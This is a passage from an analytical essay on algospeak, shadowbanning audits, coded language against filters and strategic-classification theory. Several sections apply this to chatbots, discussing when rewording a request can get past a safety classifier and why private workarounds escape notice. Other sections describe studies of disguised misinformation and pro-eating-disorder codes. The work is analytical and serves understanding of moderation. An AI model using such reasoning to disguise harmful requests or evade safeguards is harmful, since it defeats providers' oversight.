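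BBC News lists other cases. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress posts by users who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok called this a blunt measure against bullying that it had already abandoned. In 2023, TikTok admitted to having a secret button for making chosen videos go viral. Pearlman concluded that a company with a "heater button" must have a "cooler button" too. His inference is understandable, but having one button doesn't prove that the other exists.

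Creators who suspected Instagram of suppressing political content had better evidence. Arielle Fodor, a former kindergarten teacher with more than 370,000 followers, noticed that her comic videos about the 2024 US election did badly. A Washington Post investigation found that Instagram's algorithms were giving some election content lower priority, according to Marketplace's *On Instagram, politics is the new taboo* (2024). Meta had openly limited political content since 2023 and reversed the policy in 2025.

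Twitter denied shadowbanning and sometimes blamed bugs when users found that they were hidden from other people. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, collected data on more than 2.5 million profiles and found the bug explanation statistically unlikely. Restricted accounts tended to appear in groups that interacted with one another. According to *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024), the company, now called X, had begun to acknowledge such practices in its terms of service by 2024.

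A Dutch lawsuit shows how much effort it can take to learn the cause of a restriction. In October 2023 other users told Danny Mekić, a legal academic and paying subscriber to X, that they could no longer find his account. He wrote to the company and received an automatic reply that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". He sued, and the following January X's lawyers confirmed that the restriction had been triggered by one of his posts, which broke no rule. The post criticised an EU plan to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material, and X uses automated systems to look for posts associated with such abuse. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled that X had broken its duty under the DSA to explain the restriction.

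Mekić was right that X was hiding his account, but the cause would have been harder to guess. His account also included a newspaper article he had published the day he learned of the restriction, which accused the European Commission of disinformation. Anyone going by timing would have suspected the article. His restriction was also unusually easy to prove. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, points out that anyone can type an account's name into search to check whether it is missing, whereas a demotion in recommendations leaves much less evidence.

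Some denials are technically true. Platforms usually deny shadowbanning in a sense of the word that dates from 2001, but most admit to reducing the visibility of some content, according to an article on the media-law blog Inforrm (2022). A user whose post has lost its audience is unlikely to care about the distinction. *Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) describes YouTube and Facebook as fairly open about reducing visibility, which they call their policy on "borderline content".

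Cotter (2023), in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, calls the harm such denials can do "black box gaslighting". She interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and studied their online discussions of shadowbanning. She argues that because people assume a company understands its own algorithm, the company can make users doubt what they have correctly observed and can discredit justified criticism. She also warns that the platforms' version of the truth is only partial.

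This history helps both true and false theories last. YouTube told the BBC that it has no list of banned words, which may well be true. But a creator who remembers earlier denials will probably discount this one and keep avoiding the words they think are banned.

### What audits have found

Few researchers have tested users' theories against measured reach. During the Israel–Hamas war, hundreds of people accused Instagram of hiding posts that supported Palestinians, and they had several theories about what triggered it. Journalists at The Markup came closest to such a test in February 2024, when they checked some of these theories with 70 new accounts.

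Instagram did hide most of the war photographs from the page for the invented hashtag. Only nine of 29 appeared there, compared with 158 of 172 other posts, so the war photographs were about 8.5 times as likely to be hidden. They showed tanks, soldiers and ruined buildings, but no blood or casualties. Instagram did not tell the accounts about the restriction.

The tests did not support the other theories. Accounts that followed and shared pro-Israeli or pro-Palestinian material did equally well when they posted everyday photographs. Using a banned hashtag made no lasting difference, since 39 of the 40 posts in that test eventually appeared. When the journalists falsely reported the war photographs for violations, the number visible rose from two to four. Users were therefore right that Instagram was hiding posts about the war, but the evidence suggested that it did so because of the pictures,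 not because of the side the user was on. Meta denied deliberately suppressing any particular voice.

This was a small test, with ten accounts in most groups. All the accounts were new, and testers ran several from the same devices, which Instagram may have noticed. Hashtag pages are also only one place where people see posts. An established Palestinian journalist might have had a very different experience.

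In a larger study, Ibrahim and Girmay recorded the view counts of 2,753 TikTok videos every hour in April 2026. The videos came from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three subjects: Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, and immigration enforcement. When they treated every hourly reading as a separate piece of evidence, the gap in views per follower between the sides appeared to have odds of less than one in 10<sup>140</sup> of arising by chance. The gap disappeared when they compared accounts instead of hourly readings.

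The hourly readings were misleading because a video's views at three o'clock are almost the same as its views at two, so counting both adds almost no information. To show this, the researchers assigned accounts to sides at random, so that no real difference could exist. The hourly method still found a significant gap 95 per cent of the time. The real sides also differed in ways unrelated to opinion. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one and posted mostly in Arabic.

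They did find that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos received more likes, shares and saves per view. A creator with an unusually keen audience could easily conclude that the videos deserved more views than TikTok was giving them.

The study could have missed a bias strong enough for the favoured side to win about seven in ten random pairings of accounts. Because it compared one side with the other, it would also miss a platform that demoted all political videos equally, which is close to what the "music festival" posters believed. On immigration enforcement, the study had only 11 usable accounts, too few for any conclusion.

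In *Silenced on social media*, Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) repeatedly tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts for shadowbans. According to Ibrahim and Girmay's summary, they found that shadowbans were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots. In *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (2021), the same team found little sign that Twitter targeted the right, as was popularly believed, after allowing for incivility, bot-like behaviour and the size of an account's network.

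There seem to be no public audits of this kind for AI tools. ChatGPT users proved in 2025 that a hidden safety router existed, but not what triggered it. Nobody appears to have systematically tested the forum theories that Gao and colleagues collected, such as the supposed ban on "headshot". A researcher could run a simple test by sending the same request many times with and without the suspected word, in random order and from several accounts, and counting the refusals. But the tools' rules against workarounds might cover such a test, and a company could mistake hundreds of near-identical requests for an attack.

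## How coded language works and spreads

Many people who believe that a filter looks for certain words change those words. The habit of avoiding some words is much older than filters. In Other Words' *Is Social Media Censorship Unaliving Language*, the linguist Erica Brozovsky points out that anyone who asks for the restroom instead of the toilet is already censoring themselves. That kind of euphemism spares the listener's feelings, while algospeak has to get past a machine and still make sense to human readers.

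If a coded word is too similar to the word it replaces, the filter will catch it, and if it is too different, readers won't know what it means.

### Kinds of alteration

TikTok users were posting all the examples in the table below by 2022. The table's categories come from *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), which sorts coded expressions by how a reader works out the hidden meaning. Two people labelled 2,000 posts from TikTok and the smaller network Bluesky, and the researchers then tested whether AI models could tell which posts contained coded language. The last column gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had seen four worked examples but no description of the categories.

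| Kind | Example | How a reader recovers the meaning | Coded posts of this kind that GPT-5.4 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | "le$bian" for "lesbian" | Sees through the odd character | 80% |
| Sound | "seggs" for "sex" | Says it aloud | 65% |
| Symbols | A peach emoji for buttocks | Notices the resemblance | 83% |
| Paraphrase | "opposite of love" for "hate" | Works it out from the description | 65% |
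| New word from familiar parts | "unalive" for "kill" | Puts the parts together | 52% |
| Repurposed word | "accountant" for "sex worker" | Has to know already | 56% |

A dollar sign in the middle of a word is a strong hint that the writer is using coded language, but a post that uses "accountant" as a code word looks like any other post about an accountant. People also combined methods in 257 of the 1,737 coded expressions in the sample. To write "Anti-Fascist Action" as 161, for example, the writer shortens it to AFA and then replaces each letter with its position in the alphabet.

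GPT-5.4 and two other large models classified between 78 and 82 per cent of the posts correctly without a description of the kinds. Two small classifiers, which the researchers had trained on labelled posts, classified 68 per cent correctly, not much better than the 55 per cent they would have scored by calling every post uncoded. The test was hard for the small classifiers because the researchers made sure that no keyword appeared in both the training and the test data. But a platform's filter faces the same problem whenever users invent a word.

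Adding a description of every kind of coded language to GPT-5.4's instructions raised its accuracy to 84 per cent, but it also marked more ordinary phrases as coded. Recognising a code doesn't settle whether a post breaks a rule, because a support group and a harasser may both write "unalive" in place of the same word.

These figures don't show how common coded language is, because the researchers looked for posts likely to contain it. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, read an unselected set of 5,391 Google Maps reviews of American restaurants that contained Chinese characters. Only 19, or 0.35 per cent, were coded. The paper's title comes from a coded complaint. *Bu hao chi*, Chinese for "not tasty", sounds like *bao chi*, or "newspaper eat", when said quickly. Reviewers may write like this because they fear retaliation from the owner, so coded wording does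 not always mean that the writer is avoiding a filter. The proportion of coded posts could be much higher for subjects that platforms police closely.

### Why creators use algospeak, and what it costs them

The best evidence about why people use coded language comes from *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (Steen, Yurechko and Klug, 2023), which is based on interviews with 19 TikTok creators in the summer of 2022. The researchers searched TikTok for 70 known algospeak terms and wrote to 198 people who had used them. The interviewees had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers, and most lived in the United States.

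Nearly all of the creators used algospeak for subjects they believed TikTok's rules allowed, such as sex education, gay and lesbian life, race and mental health. One creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, wrote out the word "harassment" in a video, and TikTok removed the video as harassment. The creator found that partly masking the word kept videos up. TikTok also removed a sex educator's video over an anatomical diagram, while leaving up videos that the educator considered openly explicit.

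The same team's shorter paper, Klug, Steen and Yurechko's *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (2023), describes a queer creator who used an anti-gay slur in its reclaimed sense and repeatedly had videos removed for hate speech. It also describes a book reviewer who replaced the word "murder" when discussing murders in novels, to avoid a violation for dangerous acts.

Most of the creators had concluded that TikTok searched captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords, so they changed written words first and often said the ordinary words aloud. Those who suspected that the software also analyzed audio began to whisper or use gestures.

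Using coded language takes effort. A sex educator complained of spending more time dodging "this little community guidelines bot" than making videos that were "genuine and helpful". Creators also had to make sure their intended audience could still find the videos, which is harder if people search for the ordinary word. Some creators said their viewers found the code words funny, but several resented having to use them.

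A few creators doubted that algospeak was necessary. Three thought that others might be blaming suppression for videos that had done badly, and one of them called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". By contrast, a creator who posted social commentary put its success rate at 90 per cent. Nobody had compared the same videos with and without code words, so the videos might have stayed up without them.

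The interviews are convincing evidence that people who post permitted content use algospeak, but they cannot show what proportion of algospeak is innocent. The researchers excluded videos with graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism when recruiting participants, and the creators they interviewed were judging their own work.

The burden of working around filters probably falls unevenly. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist who studies what she calls "linguistic self-censorship", told the University of Illinois news bureau that TikTok's practices disproportionately affect already marginalised users. Interviews with 21 queer users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, revealed similar efforts to disguise queer subjects. Unlike users of Western platforms, some of them had learned directly from a moderator why a decision was made.

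### A message for people, overheard by a machine

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure how far a writer can change a message before readers lose the meaning. They started from the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of conversation as a joint activity. In this account, a speaker and an addressee rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share, and both try to keep the effort of understanding low. Bystanders outside the conversation may overhear it. In algospeak, human readers are the addressees and the filter is the bystander. Traditional codes instead keep other people out, and a machine with the key can read them easily.

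The more words a writer changes, the less likely the filter is to detect the message and the fewer readers will understand it. Fillies and colleagues assume that someone spreading harmful content wants the largest possible value of

*U* × (1 − *D*),

where *U* is the share of readers who understand and *D* is the probability of detection. A message that everyone understands and the filter always catches scores zero, and so does one that always gets through and nobody understands.

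To see how *U* and *D* change, the researchers wrote 20 short false statements about COVID-19, such as a claim that masks starve the brain of oxygen. They checked that GPT-4o recognised each statement as misinformation and had it pick out the six words that mattered most to its verdict. A researcher then altered these words by hand, starting with the most important, using seven strategies: two kinds of respelling, abbreviations, emoji, paraphrase, spellings based on sound, and code words, which are ordinary words with a new meaning. The researcher applied each strategy to every statement at five levels, altering from about 10 to 50 per cent of the sentence, which produced 700 items.

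Seven models from six developers then judged whether each item contained misinformation, by majority vote over three attempts, and tried to restore the original words. The restoration task served as a proxy for human understanding.

The researchers summarised the results with a two-parameter logistic curve, an S-shaped curve common in studies of perception. For detection it can be written as

*D*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*k*(*d* − *x*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>),

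where *d* is the number of altered words. The parameter *x*<sub>0</sub> is the number at which detection falls to one half, and *k* sets how sharply it falls around that point. A curve of the same shape describes understanding. Fillies and colleagues call the point where most readers lose the meaning the "majority understandable modulation" point, and they argue that algospeak turns into a private code beyond it.

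For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that the paper examines in most detail, *x*<sub>0</sub> for code words was about 2.7 and *k* about 1.5. On this curve, the model detects 93 per cent of statements with one code word, because the rest of the sentence is intact, but only 39 per cent of those with three. Its understanding failed with far fewer code words than its detection did, and it restored the original statement only 40 per cent of the time when there was a single unfamiliar code word.

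A writer who used one code word would have a 7 per cent chance of escaping detection. If human readers did no better than the model, 40 per cent of them would understand the message, so *U* × (1 − *D*) would be only about 3 per cent. Using more code words would help the message get past the filter, but almost nobody would understand it. An unfamiliar code word is therefore close to useless for reaching the public.

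If the audience already knows the code, though, understanding barely drops as code words accumulate, while detection falls as before. Code words work only where the writer and readers share them in advance, or where the context makes the meaning obvious. The people who posted about a "music festival" in Los Angeles could count on viewers having heard about the protests.

Respellings showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o-mini could usually restore the original word, and it still flagged more than 80 per cent of the statements at the highest level when the new spelling was not a real word. Models' training data contains many words with numbers and symbols in place of letters. A respelling that gets past a simple list of banned words may therefore fail against a filter built on a language model.

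The general pattern held across models. Detection fell steadily as alteration increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and models' ability to restore words fell steadily in 33. The exact thresholds are less dependable. The paper's appendix puts the halfway point at 3.7 code words for GPT-4o-mini, not 2.7, and between 1.7 and 2.7 for the other six models.

No people read the items, so the study cannot show how many TikTok users would understand them. Real viewers also have the video, the comments and some idea of who is posting to help them. The scoring required a nearly exact match with the original words. Someone can understand a paraphrase and still guess a different word, which probably explains some of the poor results for paraphrase.

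The detection results are also hard to interpret. If unrelated words replace the important parts of a false claim, the altered sentence may no longer make a claim about COVID-19, and a model that finds no misinformation in it is arguably right. Finally, the test used only 20 sentences, all in English and on one topic, and a researcher invented the alterations instead of collecting them from users. The finding about unfamiliar code words is plausible on general grounds, but the numbers should be checked with human readers.

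### Bans and variants

A code word has to become well known to be useful, but this also makes it easy for a platform to find. When the platform blocks a term, users invent variants. Moderators notice the variants that catch on, the platform blocks those too, and the cycle repeats.

In *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs*, an article on the news site Journalism.co.uk, Klug said that once TikTok recognises digits in place of letters, people switch to new codes, images or gestures. The creators in his study had noticed this, and one said people started writing "seggs" because TikTok had learned to recognise "s3x". When the researchers searched for their 70 terms in 2022, three returned no videos, only a reminder of the rules or a crisis helpline.

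The best-documented case of coded language comes from pro-eating-disorder communities on Instagram, which present disordered eating as a way of life instead of an illness. Instagram blocked searches for several of their hashtags and put warnings on others, and users responded by respelling the tags. In *#thyghgapp*, titled after one of these respellings, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They found that posts under the respelled tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community.

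The university's press release, Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), went further, claiming in its headline that bans make the problem worse. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it. People who bother to find a respelled tag are probably more committed to the community, and perhaps more unwell, than those who used the original. If the ban drove away casual users, posts under the variants would look more extreme even if nobody had changed. To measure the ban's effect, researchers would need to compare the banned tags with similar ones that Instagram had left alone. Chancellor suggested letting people search for the tags and showing them links to sources of help.

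In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied more than two million Instagram posts and found that spelling variation in the community became more frequent over time. They point out that unusual spelling also builds solidarity and sets a group apart from outsiders. Members may therefore keep inventing spellings because they enjoy belonging, whether or not Instagram blocks the old ones.

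Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes a further step, in which users had stopped adding hashtags or any other text that would connect their posts with eating disorders. Keyword blocks cannot catch such posts, but like-minded people also have a harder time finding them.

Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026), in *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, report that users posting short videos now also take over tags with ordinary meanings, which a platform cannot block without hiding a lot of innocent content. They may spread the message across picture, sound and text. The paper's example is a video of an empty bowl with the caption "breakfast" and a slow song about wanting a perfect body. Each part is harmless on its own, but a viewer who knows the community will understand the combination.

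The meaning of such signals changes quickly. Images of Korean pop stars, for example, were less common in this kind of content before the early 2020s. Studies can take one or two years to be published, and by then users may be using different signals. Shaveet and colleagues therefore propose a collection of videos that clinicians and people who know the current codes would continuously label. They give examples but do not show how common the new forms are or how many of them platforms miss.

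The cycle can also work against users, who lose some of their audience with every new code until people learn it. Newcomers have the most to learn. Fillies and colleagues argue that moderation gains something by pushing harmful groups from loose paraphrase into a more formal code, because this makes the groups harder for outsiders to join. But people who post permitted content lose audience in the same way. For example, a sex educator who has to keep changing vocabulary loses the viewers who know least about the subject.

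People also use some code words where no filter requires them. The New Inquiry's *Tiktok LLM* cites "unaliving" in the publicity for a book, and quotes a teacher whose student had written "un-alive" in an email. Lexicographers have begun to record this vocabulary, as Wright and Zimmer did in *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal *American Speech*. "Unalive" began as a way around moderation, but people who label posts can no longer treat it as good evidence that the writer was avoiding a filter.

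### When the listener is a machine

Someone who prompts a chatbot is writing for a model, not a human audience. The filter may be a second model or part of the same one. Rewording a prompt helps only if the filter fails to recognise something that the chatbot still understands.

How often this happens depends on the filter. If a company puts a small classifier in front of a powerful model, the gap in ability between them may be large. Firoozfar and colleagues' test gives a rough idea of this gap, since large models did better than small classifiers, although it tested coded language in posts rather than harmful requests. If the classifier is itself a capable language model, as Anthropic's are, users should have less of a gap to exploit.

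When the refusal comes from the model's own training, there is no separate filter to evade, but the model might still understand a request in wording it has not learned to refuse. Fillies and colleagues found a possible sign of this, since some alterations to the text made a model miss misinformation even though it could still restore most of the words. They suggest that developers may have trained the models to detect misinformation mainly in cleaner text. But the models in the study were classifying statements rather than carrying out requests, so it does not show that coded prompts get past refusals.

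A provider may still catch a disguised request by checking the model's reply. A model that has understood the request will usually answer in plain language, so a classifier can read the answer without decoding the question. Social platforms have no direct equivalent, because readers interpret a coded post in their heads, where the platform can't check.

New slang is also less useful with a chatbot. Algospeak works because TikTok users can teach each other a word within days, while the filter may need new training data to recognise it. A chatbot is likely to be no better than the filter at recognising a word invented after the chatbot was trained, unless it can work out the meaning from context.

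Misunderstanding can also do more damage with a chatbot than with a coded caption. A viewer who doesn't understand a caption scrolls past, but a chatbot may answer the wrong question. If the home canner from the first section replaces "botulinum toxin" with something vague about spoiled beans, she may get past the filter but receive advice about mould, which calls for different precautions. She can't easily tell that the new wording changed the answer.

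A private workaround doesn't have to become popular, so it avoids the publicity that exposes algospeak. A chatbot user needs wording that works only once, with one model. The provider has the conversation in its logs, but it has no hashtag to search for and no large group of users repeating the same word.

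## What theory predicts when people adapt to a rule they cannot see

A sex educator who respells a word and a chatbot user who leaves out the name of a toxin both have to decide whether getting past the filter is worth the trouble. Computer scientists and economists study such decisions under the name strategic classification, usually using bank loans or college admissions as examples. Their models describe people only by what they stand to gain or lose. This leaves out a great deal, but it lets researchers calculate who will change their behaviour, who will be worse off as a result, and whether hiding the rule helps.

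### A rule everyone can see

Students whose parents own many books tend to do better at school. If a school used the number of books to decide whom to admit, parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a game with two players. The designer publishes a rule *f*, which gives +1 to people it accepts and −1 to people it rejects. Each person then sees the rule and may change how they appear, from *x* to *y*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Finally, the designer applies the rule to the new appearance. The designer wants decisions that are right about the original person, while the person chooses

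Δ(*x*) = argmax<sub>*y*</sub> [*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)],

which is the appearance with the best result after subtracting the cost. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected person changes only if some acceptable appearance costs less than 2 to reach. Anyone the rule already accepts stays as they are.

To apply this to a filter, suppose the wording of every request has a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and the filter blocks scores of 0.6 or more. Requests that originally score below 0.6 are harmless and the rest are harmful, so the filter would make no mistakes if nobody reworded anything. Lowering the score by 0.1 takes one unit of effort, and an answer is worth two units of effort to the user. Users will therefore lower their scores by almost 0.2 if they need to, and harmful requests that originally score below 0.8 will get through.

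A designer who expects this can lower the threshold to 0.4. Getting under it is then too much work for anyone who starts at 0.6 or above, so the filter again stops every harmful request. But people whose harmless requests score between 0.4 and 0.6 must now disguise them to get through.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this effort by honest people the social burden. It is the least effort a person who deserves acceptance must make to get it, averaged over all such people. The table gives the burden for three thresholds, assuming that harmless requests are equally common at every score from 0 to 0.6.

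| Filter blocks at | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests that need a disguise | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | None | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | None | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.33 |

Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general, provided that it is always harder to look more deserving. If a designer improves accuracy by moving away from the rule that would be best without gaming, the burden on honest people rises too. The most accurate rule imposes the largest burden of any rule worth considering, and they argue that institutions should often choose a rule between these two, like the one in the middle row of the table.

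They also showed that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. Suppose that rewording takes twice as much effort for people writing in a second language, so they can lower their scores by only about 0.1. A threshold of 0.4 then blocks all their harmless requests that score between 0.5 and 0.6.

Attackers may also want an answer more than honest users do. If an answer is worth 4 to attackers, they can lower their scores by almost 0.4, so the designer has to lower the threshold to 0.2 to stop them. Honest users, who still value an answer at 2, must then disguise requests that score between 0.2 and 0.4 and give up on those above 0.4. A filter strict enough to stop determined attackers can therefore shut out honest users who want the answer less.

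### The same rule, hidden

Designers often hide a rule to avoid these problems. If users could learn nothing about the rule, the filter in the example could block at 0.6 with no mistakes and no burden, because nobody would know how to reword a request. But Hardt and colleagues warned that secrecy is not a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

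In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied users who learn part of a hidden rule. In their model, users guess the rule from other people's cases and the decisions on them, then adapt to their guess. The designer makes the real rule strict enough to withstand gaming by people who know it, then keeps it secret and hopes users' guesses will be close enough.

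Suppose the designer has set the threshold at 0.4 and users believe it is 0.5. Someone whose harmless request scores 0.45 sends it unchanged, and someone whose harmless request scores 0.55 rewords it to score just under 0.5. The filter blocks both, along with every other harmless request between 0.4 and 0.6, all of which would have got through if users had known the threshold. Even a tiny mistake, such as believing the threshold is 0.41, would cause just as many wrong decisions, because users stop rewording as soon as they think they are safe.

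Users who think the filter is stricter than it is make different mistakes. If they believe the threshold is 0.3, those between 0.3 and 0.4 disguise requests that would have passed anyway, and those between 0.5 and 0.6 give up because they think a disguise would take too much effort.

Ghalme and colleagues call the designer's loss the price of opacity:

price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*).

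Here *f̂* is the rule users have inferred. The first term is the designer's error rate when users adapt to *f̂*, and the second is the error rate when they adapt to the real rule, *f*. If the price is positive, the designer would make fewer mistakes by publishing *f*.

In this model, everyone whose outcome changes because of secrecy would be accepted under the published rule but is rejected under the hidden one. Some of these people did not deserve acceptance, so rejecting them corrects a mistake, but these corrections cannot outnumber the mistakes made under the published rule. The main result is therefore that secrecy increases the error rate if it changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice the error rate under the published rule, because most of those changes must then be new mistakes.

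The condition is sufficient but not generally necessary, and secrecy can also help the designer. Suppose the filter still blocks at 0.6 but users believe the threshold is 0.7. People with harmful requests between 0.6 and 0.8 then reword too little or not at all, and the filter stops them, while harmless requests pass unchanged. Secrecy helps because the designer has not already tightened the rule to allow for gaming, so the people secrecy confuses are the ones the filter should stop. Ghalme and colleagues also found a negative price of opacity in one of their simulations. If a designer knows how users will misjudge the rule, the designer can plan for this, and the usual guarantees for learning a good rule apply again.

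The researchers tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from the lending website Prosper, with simulated borrowers who could change details such as the amount requested. When each borrower had seen only a few other cases, secrecy reduced the classifier's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The loss was still about 4 points when they had seen 4,096 cases, far more than any real borrower would see.

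Some simulated borrowers did worse by trying to adapt. One would have received a loan if she had left her application alone. But nearly all her contacts on the site had failed to get one, so she concluded that the rule was stricter than it was, and the changes she made led to a rejection. People with few connections had less to learn from and were more likely to do worse this way. A chatbot user who reads a forum full of complaints about refusals could make a similar mistake and add suspicious-sounding explanations to a question that the filter would have allowed.

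Evidence from real people is more favourable to secrecy. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,557 people in Kenya installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. They could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners, and some also saw details of the rule it used. Revealing the rule reduced the performance of standard models by 23 per cent on average, but models that accounted for how hard each behaviour is to fake lost only about 8 per cent.

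The two studies are compatible. The standard models in Kenya resemble a filter that still blocks at 0.6, where secrecy should help most. The models designed to withstand manipulation were much less vulnerable to disclosure. Disclosure improved results in the loan simulation, but the Kenya experiment gives no sign that it improved these models. It is therefore risky to assume that hiding a filter backfires. That depends on how the company set the filter and how much users find out, and outsiders usually know neither.

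### Learning from repeated tries

In the loan simulation, people adapt once and the rule stays fixed. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) examines a designer who keeps changing the rule as people arrive one at a time. People cannot see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. If γ is close to 0, people respond almost entirely to the most recent of these rules, and if it is close to 1, old rules count almost as much as new ones.

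In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the designer's mistakes by a factor that grows like 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the factor is the largest number of different starting points that people can disguise as the same thing. This number could be enormous for language, since people can reword many different requests into the same bland sentence. Both bounds assume the most unfavourable sequence of people, so a real filter might do much better. But they fit the experience of creators who keep avoiding words long after a platform has stopped looking for them.

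The designer also has trouble learning from past behavior. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that a designer sees only how people behave under the current rule, and can't always tell how they would have behaved under another. A company can't find out what would happen at a threshold of 0.5 just by rerunning its logged requests, because users wrote them with the current filter in mind.

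Users who pool their results can quickly erode the protection that secrecy gives. In simulations reported in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), people observed the decisions of a fixed hidden rule that the designer had chosen to exploit their uncertainty. Within 100 observations, the rule's accuracy fell to what it would have been if everyone knew the rule. Accuracy held up better when the designer picked a rule at random from several for each decision, because even people who know all the possible rules cannot tell which one they will face. Randomness has a drawback for a chatbot, though, because a user whose request fails can send it again and hope for a more lenient rule.

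A designer can also reveal part of the rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of a company that announces that a job interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Cautious applicants have to prepare for both, which discourages those who are weak in one. In one simulation, publishing a single rule gave 88.4 per cent accuracy, while publishing three possible rules, including the real one, gave 99.2 per cent. In another simulation, the burden on deserving people fell at first as the number of possible rules grew, then rose moderately. The best outcome was usually somewhere between full secrecy and full disclosure. But the result depends on people preparing for the worst case, and they have little reason to prepare that way if they can find out at once by trying.

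### When a filter learns from the people it has changed

Companies retrain filters on recent data, which contains wording that people adopted because of the previous filter. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a general theory of this kind of feedback loop. It calls a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

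They write *D*(θ) for the data that arise once a model with settings θ is in use. Each round of retraining fits a new model to the data that the last one produced:

θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>*Z*∼*D*(θ<sub>*t*</sub>)</sub> ℓ(*Z*; θ),

where ℓ(*Z*; θ) is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it does on a case *Z*. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best model for the data it produces.

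A stable point may not be the best threshold the designer could choose. Suppose that requests are equally common at every score from 0 to 1, that the designer starts with a threshold of 0.6, and that reviewers label every logged request correctly. Harmful requests from 0.6 to 0.8 gather just below 0.6. Retraining lowers the threshold slightly to catch them, and people respond by rewording a little more. As the threshold falls, honest users have to reword too, so more of the requests just below it are harmless. When the threshold reaches 0.5, half of those requests are harmless and half are harmful. Blocking them would cause as many mistakes as it prevents, so retraining stops there. A designer who had anticipated people's responses could have chosen 0.4 and made no mistakes, though more honest users would have had to reword their requests.

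Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a single stable point if the loss is smooth and curves enough to have one clear minimum, and the data don't react too strongly to changes in the model. Formally, retraining converges if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ measures the curvature of the loss (not the γ used for memory) and β measures its smoothness. Any stable point is then also close to the best possible model if the loss doesn't change too abruptly from one case to another. A filter with a hard threshold doesn't meet these conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining will settle in the example above, although it does.

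If people change their behaviour too much in response to each new model, retraining may never settle. In the simplest case, the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, so the model alternates between two answers for ever. A filter for coded language could do something similar. If a platform that has blocked one code word retrains its filter only on recent posts, the filter may start blocking the replacement but stop blocking the original, so users can go back to it. Keeping old examples in the training data would help prevent this. Björkegren and colleagues also simulated the common practice of keeping a rule secret and retraining it from time to time, and found that the rule could converge slowly or not at all.

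Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. Suppose that the average outcome is

α*f*\* + β*h*,

where *f*\* is a signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, *h* is the current model's prediction, and α and β are their strengths (β no longer stands for smoothness). Hardt proved that retraining can recover the pattern of *f*\* even if β is much larger than α, provided that the designer penalises large predictions or rescales the model after each round. If clicks on a website depend 90 per cent on how the model ranks items and 10 per cent on their quality, retraining of this kind eventually ranks them by quality.

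He applied the same idea to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If every training round uses 10 per cent fresh human text and 90 per cent text from the latest model, the distance from the human pattern shrinks by a tenth each round. After 22 rounds, it is about a tenth of its original size. The distance shrinks much more slowly if developers also keep all the old generated text.

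For a filter, the stable signal might come from expert reviewers who judge what people were asking for, regardless of what the filter decided. But reviewers would have to understand the new wording, and the theory assumes unlimited data. Language also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Hardt shows that the influence of the starting point can still fade with retraining when the signal changes, but retraining may then not converge to a single point. His analysis of language models also covers text that models generate, rather than prompts that users disguise.

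### Gaming and real change

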